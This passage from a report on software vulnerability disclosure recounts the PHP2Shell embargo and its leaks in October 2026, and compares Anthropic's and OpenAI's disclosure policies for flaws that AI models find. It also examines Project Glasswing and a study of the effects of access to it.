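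So an embargo could fail because of an intruder, an accident or a fix that looked suspicious, and even a successful embargo could leave out people who needed the warning. PHP's developers ran into several of these problems within two days in October 2026.

### A flaw that PHP's developers had known about since 2024

On 21 October, the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays developers to work on the PHP language, published *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). It describes two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server.

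In 2024 the firm Quarkslab did PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer contracted by the Foundation noticed the first signs of one of the two flaws. The security team could imagine an attack but found no definite way to carry one out, and it prioritised problems with a clear effect.

The team designed several repairs and disliked all of them. Each would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to overload a site, or required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed it on the consensus process and a lack of resources. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions.

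No outside finder had set a deadline for disclosure. The deadlines in the rules of CERT/CC, Google and others all run from the day somebody reports a flaw to a vendor, so they put no pressure on developers who find one themselves. The flaw remained in millions of servers while the tools for finding a way to attack it kept improving.

The Foundation had enrolled PHP in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that pairs security researchers with open-source projects. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 and on 11 August reported a working attack based on the problem from 2024. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on 11 August. On 24 August Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, reported more ways to exploit it. Wiz had used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the Russian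 news report *Нарушения эмбарго и затягивание разработки патчей в ходе устранения уязвимостей в PHP* (OpenNET, 2026).

Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so the overlap in their findings is weak evidence of what unconnected researchers would find. Wiz's discovery is better evidence, because it found both flaws independently, apparently with a different company's model, and reported them 13 days after Calif. At a rediscovery rate of 5% a year, the chance of a second finder within 13 days would be about 0.2%. This case may overstate how often flaws are rediscovered, though, because PHP is an obvious target and people hear much less about embargoes in which nobody else finds the flaw. Not every search succeeds, either. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full danger clear.

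From 11 August, everyone the Foundation pays to work on security made the repair their top priority. The same mistake could occur in many places in the code, and Dusch said missing one would have meant another release. The team also helped prepare patches for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies that PHP's developers did not know, and Cloudflare and similar firms wrote rules to block attacks. Close to 100 vendors were eventually preparing for a release on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report.

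### The last five days

The Foundation says that coordination worked well until two days before the planned release. The times below are in UTC and come from the Foundation's statement and four other sources: Constantin (2026), *A structural failure*; Barnes (2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*; Poireault (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*; and Geniar (2026), *PHP CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619*.

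| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells the software company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP; by its own account, Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; someone tries to exploit PHP2Shell on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE identifiers begin to circulate on forums and social media |
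| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record the first of several more exploits |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, about 13:35 | PHP releases the patches, 25 minutes ahead of its revised schedule |

The most widely noticed leak was a post by the Hacker News user petecooper, who listed the identifiers and said that the flaws affected versions back to PHP 5 and could let an attacker take over a server (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The post gave the wrong release date, overstated the severity and did not explain how the flaws worked. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the identifiers were real.

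petecooper later apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user said they had wanted to alert people who patch PHP on a four-week cycle, and had not known of any embargo. The information had come from a contact. Somebody had therefore passed on the news without passing on the duty to keep quiet, and petecooper was not the only person posting about it.

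The Foundation published a warning earlier than planned and brought the release of the patches forward by a day. It did not release them at once because distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

Five hours after the identifiers appeared, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies circulated, as they had after Matasano's mistake in 2008. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the video revealed more about the flaws and, according to the Foundation, sped up others' work on exploits.

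### Lorenc and Adermann

Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that it could update its users on release day, but it published its fixed builds six hours and 19 minutes early. The Foundation objected that any attacker could study the repaired program while all other PHP users were still waiting for the fix.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, explained the decision on LinkedIn and apologised to the maintainers for the extra stress. Barnes sets out his three reasons. The first was that a lot was already public. The second was that Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad flaws in PHP. The third was that by Tuesday night several other security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. He argued that the guidelines for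 coordinated disclosure allow an early release in that situation. He also pointed out that anyone could download the new builds, not only Chainguard's customers.

Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board who says he wrote its statement, replied that nobody had confirmed any exploits. Members of the group's Slack channel had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit". The Foundation said the security team had found no working exploit by the time of the release.

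The two men were partly using the same word for different things. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, because they show that people were sending exploits before the release. The first attempt that night arrived at about 02:00 UTC on Wednesday, still Tuesday evening in the United States. But Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real server, and nobody has produced evidence of a successful attack before the release, so Adermann's account is more convincing on that point.

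The evidence that night was also hard to judge. People had posted screenshots of exploits, but Dusch said that several he checked worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. OpenNET reported that AI models had generated many fake exploits. Someone reading the group's messages on Tuesday evening could easily have believed that a working exploit was already circulating.

Lorenc and Adermann also disagree about who knew of Chainguard's plan. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately after deciding, while Adermann says Chainguard acted "without any communication with the PHP team". Both could be right if Lorenc told other security vendors but not PHP's developers. Barnes notes that neither man said exactly who was told, or when.

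Barnes, who runs the site PHP News and sides with the Foundation, argues that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. That is true of the general scanning that every website receives, but an attempt to use a particular unpublished flaw suggests that someone outside the embargo already knows about it. It would be reasonable for everyone in an embargo to reconsider the date after such attempts, even if none has succeeded.

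PHP's developers had prepared for that. In their advance warning they reserved the right to release early if details became public or if there was "evidence of active exploitation", but only for themselves. If Lorenc thought the condition had been met, he could have pressed them to release the patches to everyone. By acting alone, he protected only people who used Chainguard's builds or could quickly switch to them, and he gave attackers the repaired program to compare with the old one. Sites running PHP from Debian gained no protection until the afternoon.

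It is harder to show that his decision caused any attacks. Amazon saw exploits at 02:00, more than five hours before Chainguard's release, and Cloudflare's count of attempts before disclosure also began earlier. Chainguard exposed other users to a risk they had not agreed to, but no evidence so far connects a successful attack to those six hours.

### The attempts and the shutdowns

Nobody has established how the person who tried the exploit on 17 October knew of the flaw. Amazon thought this was probably an attacker because the request came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses, but security researchers use such services too. The person might have learned of the flaw from someone inside the embargo, or found it independently with an AI model. Tighter secrecy could have prevented a leak but not an independent discovery.

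After the news spread on 20 October, the EU's response team, CERT-EU, advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting vulnerable websites from the internet. French public bodies, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna took sites offline. Greig puts the total at hundreds.

These shutdowns were costly, and many of them probably prevented no attack, since nobody is known to have had a reliable, general exploit that day. Administrators could not have known that. But they learned enough from a warning without technical details to protect themselves before a patch existed. Supporters of limited disclosure have always said that this is the purpose of such warnings.

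Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions. Very few seem to have succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation by 26 October. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that a breach at a European government agency was connected to the flaws. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers, but he had configured the servers to make the attack easier.

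A November update to *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report from the firm Dream about what appeared to be a Chinese campaign that used AI. The attackers combined PHP2Shell with a separate flaw to take full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment connected to the US government. Dream found traces of the campaign on 25 October, four days after the patches came out.

### What the embargo achieved

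The public heard nothing about the flaws for 70 days after Calif reported them, and no successful attack is known from that period. PHP's developers used the time to write the patches and prepare for the release. Had the flaws been made public at once, users would have faced a known, critical flaw with no patch for about two months.

The embargo was much less successful at getting the patches to everyone at once. Geniar, a Belgian developer, checked the main sources of PHP about an hour after the release.

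| Where users get PHP | Fixed version available at about 14:40 UTC? |
|---|---|
| PHP's own source code and Windows builds | Yes |
| Debian 13 | Yes |
| Debian 12 | No |
| Ubuntu on Arm processors | Yes |
| Ubuntu on Intel and AMD processors | Not through the normal updater |
| Gentoo Linux | Yes |
| Official Docker images | No |
| Homebrew, for Macs | No |
| Amazon Linux 2023 | No |
| Remi's packages for Red Hat and similar systems | No, and not expected that day |

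Ubuntu's packages existed, but the servers that most machines check for updates were still offering an old list. The distributor AlmaLinux was still adapting the patches to its own versions and hoped to have packages ready for testing later that day, according to its *php2shell (CVE-2026-109618, CVE-2026-109619)* (2026). These delays probably arose partly because the release was moved forward by a day. They also support the Foundation's decision not to publish the patches as soon as the identifiers leaked, because even fewer packages would have been ready then.

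The gaps would have done far more harm if attackers had had a dependable exploit. The hour in which Docker's users had no fixed image, for example, could have been disastrous. Whether an attack worked depended heavily on how each server was set up, so the small number of victims is poor evidence of how well the embargo protected users. The danger had not passed by late October. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built an exploit that worked against ordinary server configurations, but had not released it.

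A patch prepared under embargo doesn't protect systems whose owners never install it. Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a Google security service, of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them reported versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. Cisco's researchers suggested that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. Cloudflare's filtering rules may have protected some of these sites more than the patches did, and Cloudflare could have the rules ready on release day only because it had been told in advance.

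### Which failures were new?

PHP's developers spent two years without choosing a repair, and AI did not cause that delay. Sun's customers had complained about similar delays in 1995. AI helped in this case, because Calif's working attack ended the argument about whether the flaw was dangerous. The forum leak and Calif's video were also old kinds of failure. People have always passed on rumours without the conditions attached to them, and in a group of nearly 100 vendors that can start in many places.

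A rumour had become more useful for finding a flaw than it was in 2008. Kaminsky's rivals were skilled people who had a patch to study, and it still took them 13 days. If Lorenc's account is right, Chainguard knew only that something was coming in PHP, and an AI model found the flaw the same night. Anyone who read the post on 20 October knew which software to search and how serious the flaw was, and attackers had access to capable models too. Eleven hours later Amazon recorded its first exploit of the day. It is impossible to say how much of the work on it involved AI, since the attackers could also have watched Calif's video.

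Chainguard's early release had both old and new causes. Companies with advance notice have long been tempted to protect their own users first, as Google and Cloudflare did with Heartbleed. But Google and Cloudflare patched their own servers, which gave outsiders nothing to study. Chainguard distributed the repaired program, which outsiders could study, and Dusch said that people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit much faster. Lorenc also gave the ease of finding the flaw with AI as a reason to stop waiting. Other vendors may reach the same conclusion in future embargoes. Each will be more tempted to release early if it expects another to do so, because the last to release leaves its users exposed the longest.

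One partial remedy is to keep the wider group's wait as short as possible, as linux-distros does. With PHP, that would have meant telling most vendors only when the patches were finished, although some clearly needed longer to package them. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI used the case to develop its own five-stage plan, which leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first.

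Any such plan also has to work for more than one flaw at a time. PHP's developers worked through weekends and around the clock to coordinate this release, with paid staff and help from some of the world's largest technology companies. They had also published 15 CVE identifiers since 1 July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Lorenc says Chainguard now works on hundreds of disclosures every day. Most of those must involve far fewer parties than PHP2Shell, because nobody could organise a hundred vendors that often.

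## What rules have AI developers set for the flaws their models find?

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company that finds this many flaws can take up much of a maintainer's year, so its disclosure policy matters far more than any single researcher's. AI developers have written their own policies, as rain forest puppy did in 2000. Anthropic's policy sets short deadlines, and OpenAI's sets none.

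### Anthropic's 30 days

On 16 November Anthropic announced that it would shorten the time between reporting a flaw to maintainers and publishing it. The limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for flaws of critical or high severity, and to 45 for all others. The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

Anthropic said in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that older policies assumed that people fixed flaws at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaw. It thinks neither assumption still holds, because models can help write patches and often find the same flaws as other models. It said it was seeing more rediscovery, but gave no figures.

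OpenAI described a case in June that fits this account. Its GPT-5.5 model found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. OpenAI says the patch led five of the six contestants registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If so, several of them may have been planning to use the same flaw.

The full policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows exceptions. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days, with a possible seven more. If maintainers don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, as Christey and Wysopal advised in 2002, but it still publishes at the deadline. If maintainers disagree with Anthropic about a flaw's severity, Anthropic usually accepts their view, so they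 can sometimes gain 15 days by rating the flaw as medium.

Anthropic also promises that a human researcher will generally confirm each finding before the company reports it. It says it will label findings that came from AI, include a suggested patch when it has one, and try to agree on a pace with the maintainers before sending them a large batch.

Larder's maintainers would have struggled to meet the new deadline. They received the report on day 1 and rated the flaw serious, so Anthropic would have published on day 31, or on day 45 with the extension. They finished the patch around day 41 and released it on day 48. To meet the extended deadline, they would have had to give the distributors about three days' warning instead of six.

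After a patch comes out, Anthropic usually waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. Google's Project Zero has abandoned a similar rule. Silvanovich (2026) argued in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and plans to shorten this period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

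SiCk built an exploit for Dirty Frag from a public patch, which supports Silvanovich's argument. Anthropic's wait probably still slows attackers who could run a finished exploit but could not build one, though fewer attackers will be in that position as models improve.

In November, Anthropic admitted that it had not published some serious flaws when its own 90-day limit passed, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero, by contrast, refused to give Microsoft even two extra days in 2015. Maintainers who saw Anthropic miss the first deadline may not take the new one very seriously until it publishes a few unpatched flaws.

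### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI had responded to the same trend by giving maintainers more time. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) said that OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix well. The company therefore left its timelines open-ended. Anthropic wrote its new rule 17 months later, when models were much better at finding flaws, and that may explain part of the disagreement.

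Under its revised *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainers' explicit permission. It may publish without permission if attackers are using the flaw, nobody answers, or it thinks the maintainers have not acted diligently. It can also pass the information to CERT teams, CISA or similar bodies abroad. The policy suits maintainers who are slow but cooperative, but OpenAI decides what counts as diligent, and maintainers have no fixed publication date to plan around.

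| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI, text of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | No fixed time; usually waits for permission |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without permission |
| If the maintainers don't answer | Tries a coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell a third party |
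| Who checks AI findings first | A human security researcher | A security engineer |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | No set wait |

OpenAI generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, so it avoids the terms that would have stopped Leitschuh from speaking publicly about the Zoom flaw. It also checks whether it uses the affected software before it sends a report. It could then protect its own systems before most other users hear of the flaw, as Google did with Heartbleed.

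The developers released their patches for the PHP flaws 71 days after the first report. A 30-day limit would have ended on 10 September and a 14-day extension on 24 September, almost a month before the patches were ready. Anthropic allows itself to adjust deadlines for unusually complex repairs, and it would probably have had to do so in this case because close to 100 vendors were involved.

### Five stages, and who hears first

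On 21 October, the day of the PHP release, OpenAI published a plan for critical flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch. They also use AI models to look for ways around the patch and for similar flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the patch to an older version, and a security company might write rules to block attacks.
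3. The group brings in government.
4. Once the patch and the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators to install the patch.

OpenAI proposes three tests for deciding which organisations get early notice of a flaw: how they would protect others, how long they need to prepare, and whether they can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same tests, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each organisation gets only the information it needs for its work. One might receive signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while another might receive a working exploit.

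These tests are clearer than the personal contacts that seem to have decided who heard early about Heartbleed, but they favour large companies. Cloudflare protects millions of sites and has a security team to receive the warning, while a small hosting company may need just as long to prepare and have less to offer. PHP's developers also relied on OpenAI and Wiz to reach cloud companies they did not know, so maintainers may often choose from a list someone else drew up.

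In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners informed CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and some international partners. Unlike China's reporting rules, the plan is voluntary and involves officials only after work on a patch has begun. Officials who defend government networks have good reason to want the warning, but they would learn of a critical flaw before many distributors did, and intelligence agencies in the same government keep some flaws for their own use. Users would be safer if only the officials who defend networks received the details.

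OpenAI also asked for advice on how long embargoes should last and how to handle unsupported software versions. It asked whether governments or operators should exploit a flaw to patch machines that they own or manage but can no longer log in to. It also raised the idea of a permanent scan of the whole internet that would warn site owners or patch their systems directly. Such a scan could help protect the hundreds of thousands of addresses that were running unsupported versions of PHP in October. But a patch can break the program it repairs, and an owner who never asked for it might not know why the site had stopped working.

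### Shorter deadlines for busy maintainers

Maintainers can assess fewer reports before a shorter deadline because their hours stay the same. Larder's two volunteers can assess about 3.3 reports a week, or about 43 in 90 days but only 14 in 30. If 20 reports are already waiting, the next one will reach a 30-day deadline before either volunteer has read it.

Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace should help, but it covers only Anthropic's reports. If OpenAI, Google and a dozen hobbyists also send reports to Larder, the volunteers could receive more than they can handle, even if each sender's reports would be manageable on their own.

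By late November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws in EconoTimes' report, or about 12%. The maintainers may have fixed others without telling Anthropic, and some may have heard about their flaws only recently. Even so, if Anthropic held every maintainer to a 30-day deadline, it would probably have to publish many flaws that users had no way to patch.

Anthropic accepts that the new deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It offers some of them free access to Claude, and it exempts findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS-Scanner. The new deadlines would therefore not have applied to the 45 findings that curl received in November, which is reasonable since only five were vulnerabilities. But the exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reason for hurrying, because another model is just as likely to find a flaw whether or not someone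 at Anthropic has checked it.

Hurried patches carry risks. Hendrix and Faler report in *Bugmageddon?* (2026) that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Within one week in November, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration all had outages. This suggests that rushed patches are breaking systems, though large organisations also have outages for other reasons.

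Anthropic's case for 30 days is fairly strong for a company like Microsoft, which can move engineers to urgent work. For volunteers, the number of reports matters more than the deadline. The Zero Day Initiative starts its deadline only when the vendor responds, which would help Larder's maintainers, but a vendor could stall by not replying. Anthropic could avoid both problems by keeping its deadline and sending small projects only as many reports as they can read in that time.

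### Checking a finding before anyone acts on it

Both companies promise that a person will check AI findings, and the better that check is, the less work is left for the maintainers. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduced the evidence for each flaw, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. By June they had worked on 19 projects and found hundreds of security issues, and the projects had accepted dozens of patches.

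In *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, Syed and Khan (2026) want stricter checks on both the evidence and the permission to share it. They worry that an AI system may send a different version of a report from the one a person approved, or send it to people the reviewer never considered. Under their design, an approval specifies the exact evidence, text, recipients and expiry date. If any important detail changes, the approval lapses and a person has to decide again.

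An independent organisation would also repeat the test. In simplified form, a flaw passes the strictest check if

the attack works on the flawed version **and** a matching harmless test shows nothing **and** the attack fails on the patched version.

Two AI agents run by the same company would not count as independent. A private report to the vendor would need one responsible reviewer and could be sent before a patch existed, while a public advisory would need stronger evidence and several people to sign it. AI systems could draft the text and suggest recipients, but they could not sign as a person, change an embargo or publish a CVE record.

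Parts of Syed and Khan's system would have helped with PHP, because a record of the exact version tested would have exposed the exploits that worked only against a modified copy. But Syed and Khan accept that authorised recipients can still leak information. Their system could have recorded that nobody had authorised Chainguard's early release, but it could not have prevented it.

In a test on 675 invented requests, the design accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones. With any single safeguard removed, it accepted between 25 and 75 of the invalid requests. These results show that the program enforces its designers' rules. No maintainer or vendor has tried the design on a real case, and it would need more hours from human reviewers, who are already in short supply.

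### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has also restricted who can use its strongest models to look for flaws. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was much better at finding vulnerabilities than any public model, though Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. On a US government test of exploit writing, described by Mosk, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

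Anthropic named itself and 11 others as launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. The partners could use the model to defend their own software and open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations, promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed on 2 June.

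Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers did not get access either, although they had long found many of the flaws in the partners' products.

Within a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them still unpublished. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report, gives a total of over 100,000 between April and July. Outsiders can't tell from these totals how many findings were duplicates, how many had patches or how long the vendors had known about them. A CVE record would provide some of this information, but it appears only when the flaw is published.

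### What happened to the firms with access

Mosk, a finance researcher at Queen Mary University of London, measured the effect of access to the model by comparing the 12 launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, which never had access, from October 2025 to September 2026. Other companies were also finding more flaws as AI tools improved, so a simple count before and after the April launch would not have isolated the effect of access.

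If disclosures tripled at the firms with access and rose by half at the Chinese firms, the method would credit access with doubling disclosures, since 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The method assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without access. The two groups had not clearly diverged in the months before the partners got the model, and when Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

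By this measure, Mosk estimates that access added about 36 published flaws a month to the average firm's previous 29, an increase of about 120%. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account roughly doubled. The extra flaws seem to have been mostly new discoveries, because the median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22.

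When Mosk compared them with 26 large non-Chinese firms instead, the increase was only about 40%. He ended that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined in June. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months, so the two results are compatible. But most of the 120% comes from the later months, when the Chinese firms were the only large group that certainly had no access.

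Mosk found no sign that vendors took longer to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, and Linux distributors still shipped most patches within about a day of publication. These figures leave out flaws not yet fixed. The 13 firms together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Anthropic's partners found over 10,000 serious ones in the first month, so the data may be missing a large backlog.

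Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and they were no less likely to stay active. The numbers per person were small, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Outside reports to the 13 firms still roughly tripled overall, mostly because of people with no credits in 2024.

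Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterward, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. This does not necessarily mean there were fewer attacks, because the share also falls when firms publish more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit five flaws and the number published rises from 350 to 770, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%.

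Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication. Mosk's figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction, and he calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established". The extra disclosures brought no clear increase in attacks, which is good news because Culp and Rescorla would have expected one. But the study does not show that the firms fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. The number of zero-days did not fall, though attackers had probably prepared most of those they used in the first six months after the launch before it happened.

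The comparison has other limits. Chinese vendors publish under a stricter law, although Mosk found no sign that they changed their habits around April. Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software companies, and a small vendor might not be able to fix flaws as quickly. The Chinese firms also had their own AI tools, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over weaker models rather than over no AI. Mosk also could not see whether users installed the patches, which many organisations are slow to do.

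### A head start or a closed circle?

Supporters of restricted access can argue that defenders need time with a powerful model before attackers get one like it. Mosk's results fit this view, because the firms found many serious flaws that attackers do not seem to have been using. Constantin reported that OpenAI made a similar argument about PHP, saying that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. People outside the programme also benefit. Anyone who uses Windows, including people in China, can install Microsoft's patches, and some experienced researchers moved on to software that Mythos had not yet searched.

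But the head start is short. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers can soon use a model as good as Mythos, the early access will have helped only the users who had installed the patches by then.

Critics can compare Glasswing to Zardoz, Gorsuch's private mailing list, because in both cases a small group can learn about flaws before everyone else and one party decides who belongs. Glasswing is more open in one respect, because its members normally publish the flaws they find once they have a patch, while Zardoz's members shared theirs only with each other. But Gorsuch paid for his list himself, whereas Anthropic sells the model, chooses who may use its strongest version, reports flaws in other people's software and sets the deadline for fixing them. Even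 if it does all of this carefully, it may have more influence over disclosure than CERT had in 1990.

Anthropic also has to protect a collection of flaws much larger than the Zardoz archive. By November, about 4,460 of the flaws it had identified in open-source projects had no confirmed patch. Anyone who stole the details could attack hundreds of projects before their maintainers had finished reading the reports.

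Anthropic has since widened access. In October it merged two earlier schemes into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which is open to applications from security professionals and open-source maintainers. This answers part of the criticism, because independent researchers can now apply for access. But Anthropic still judges the applications, and it does not offer its services in China or Russia. A maintainer in Shanghai cannot use Claude to check her own library, even if an American company that depends on it is searching it for flaws.
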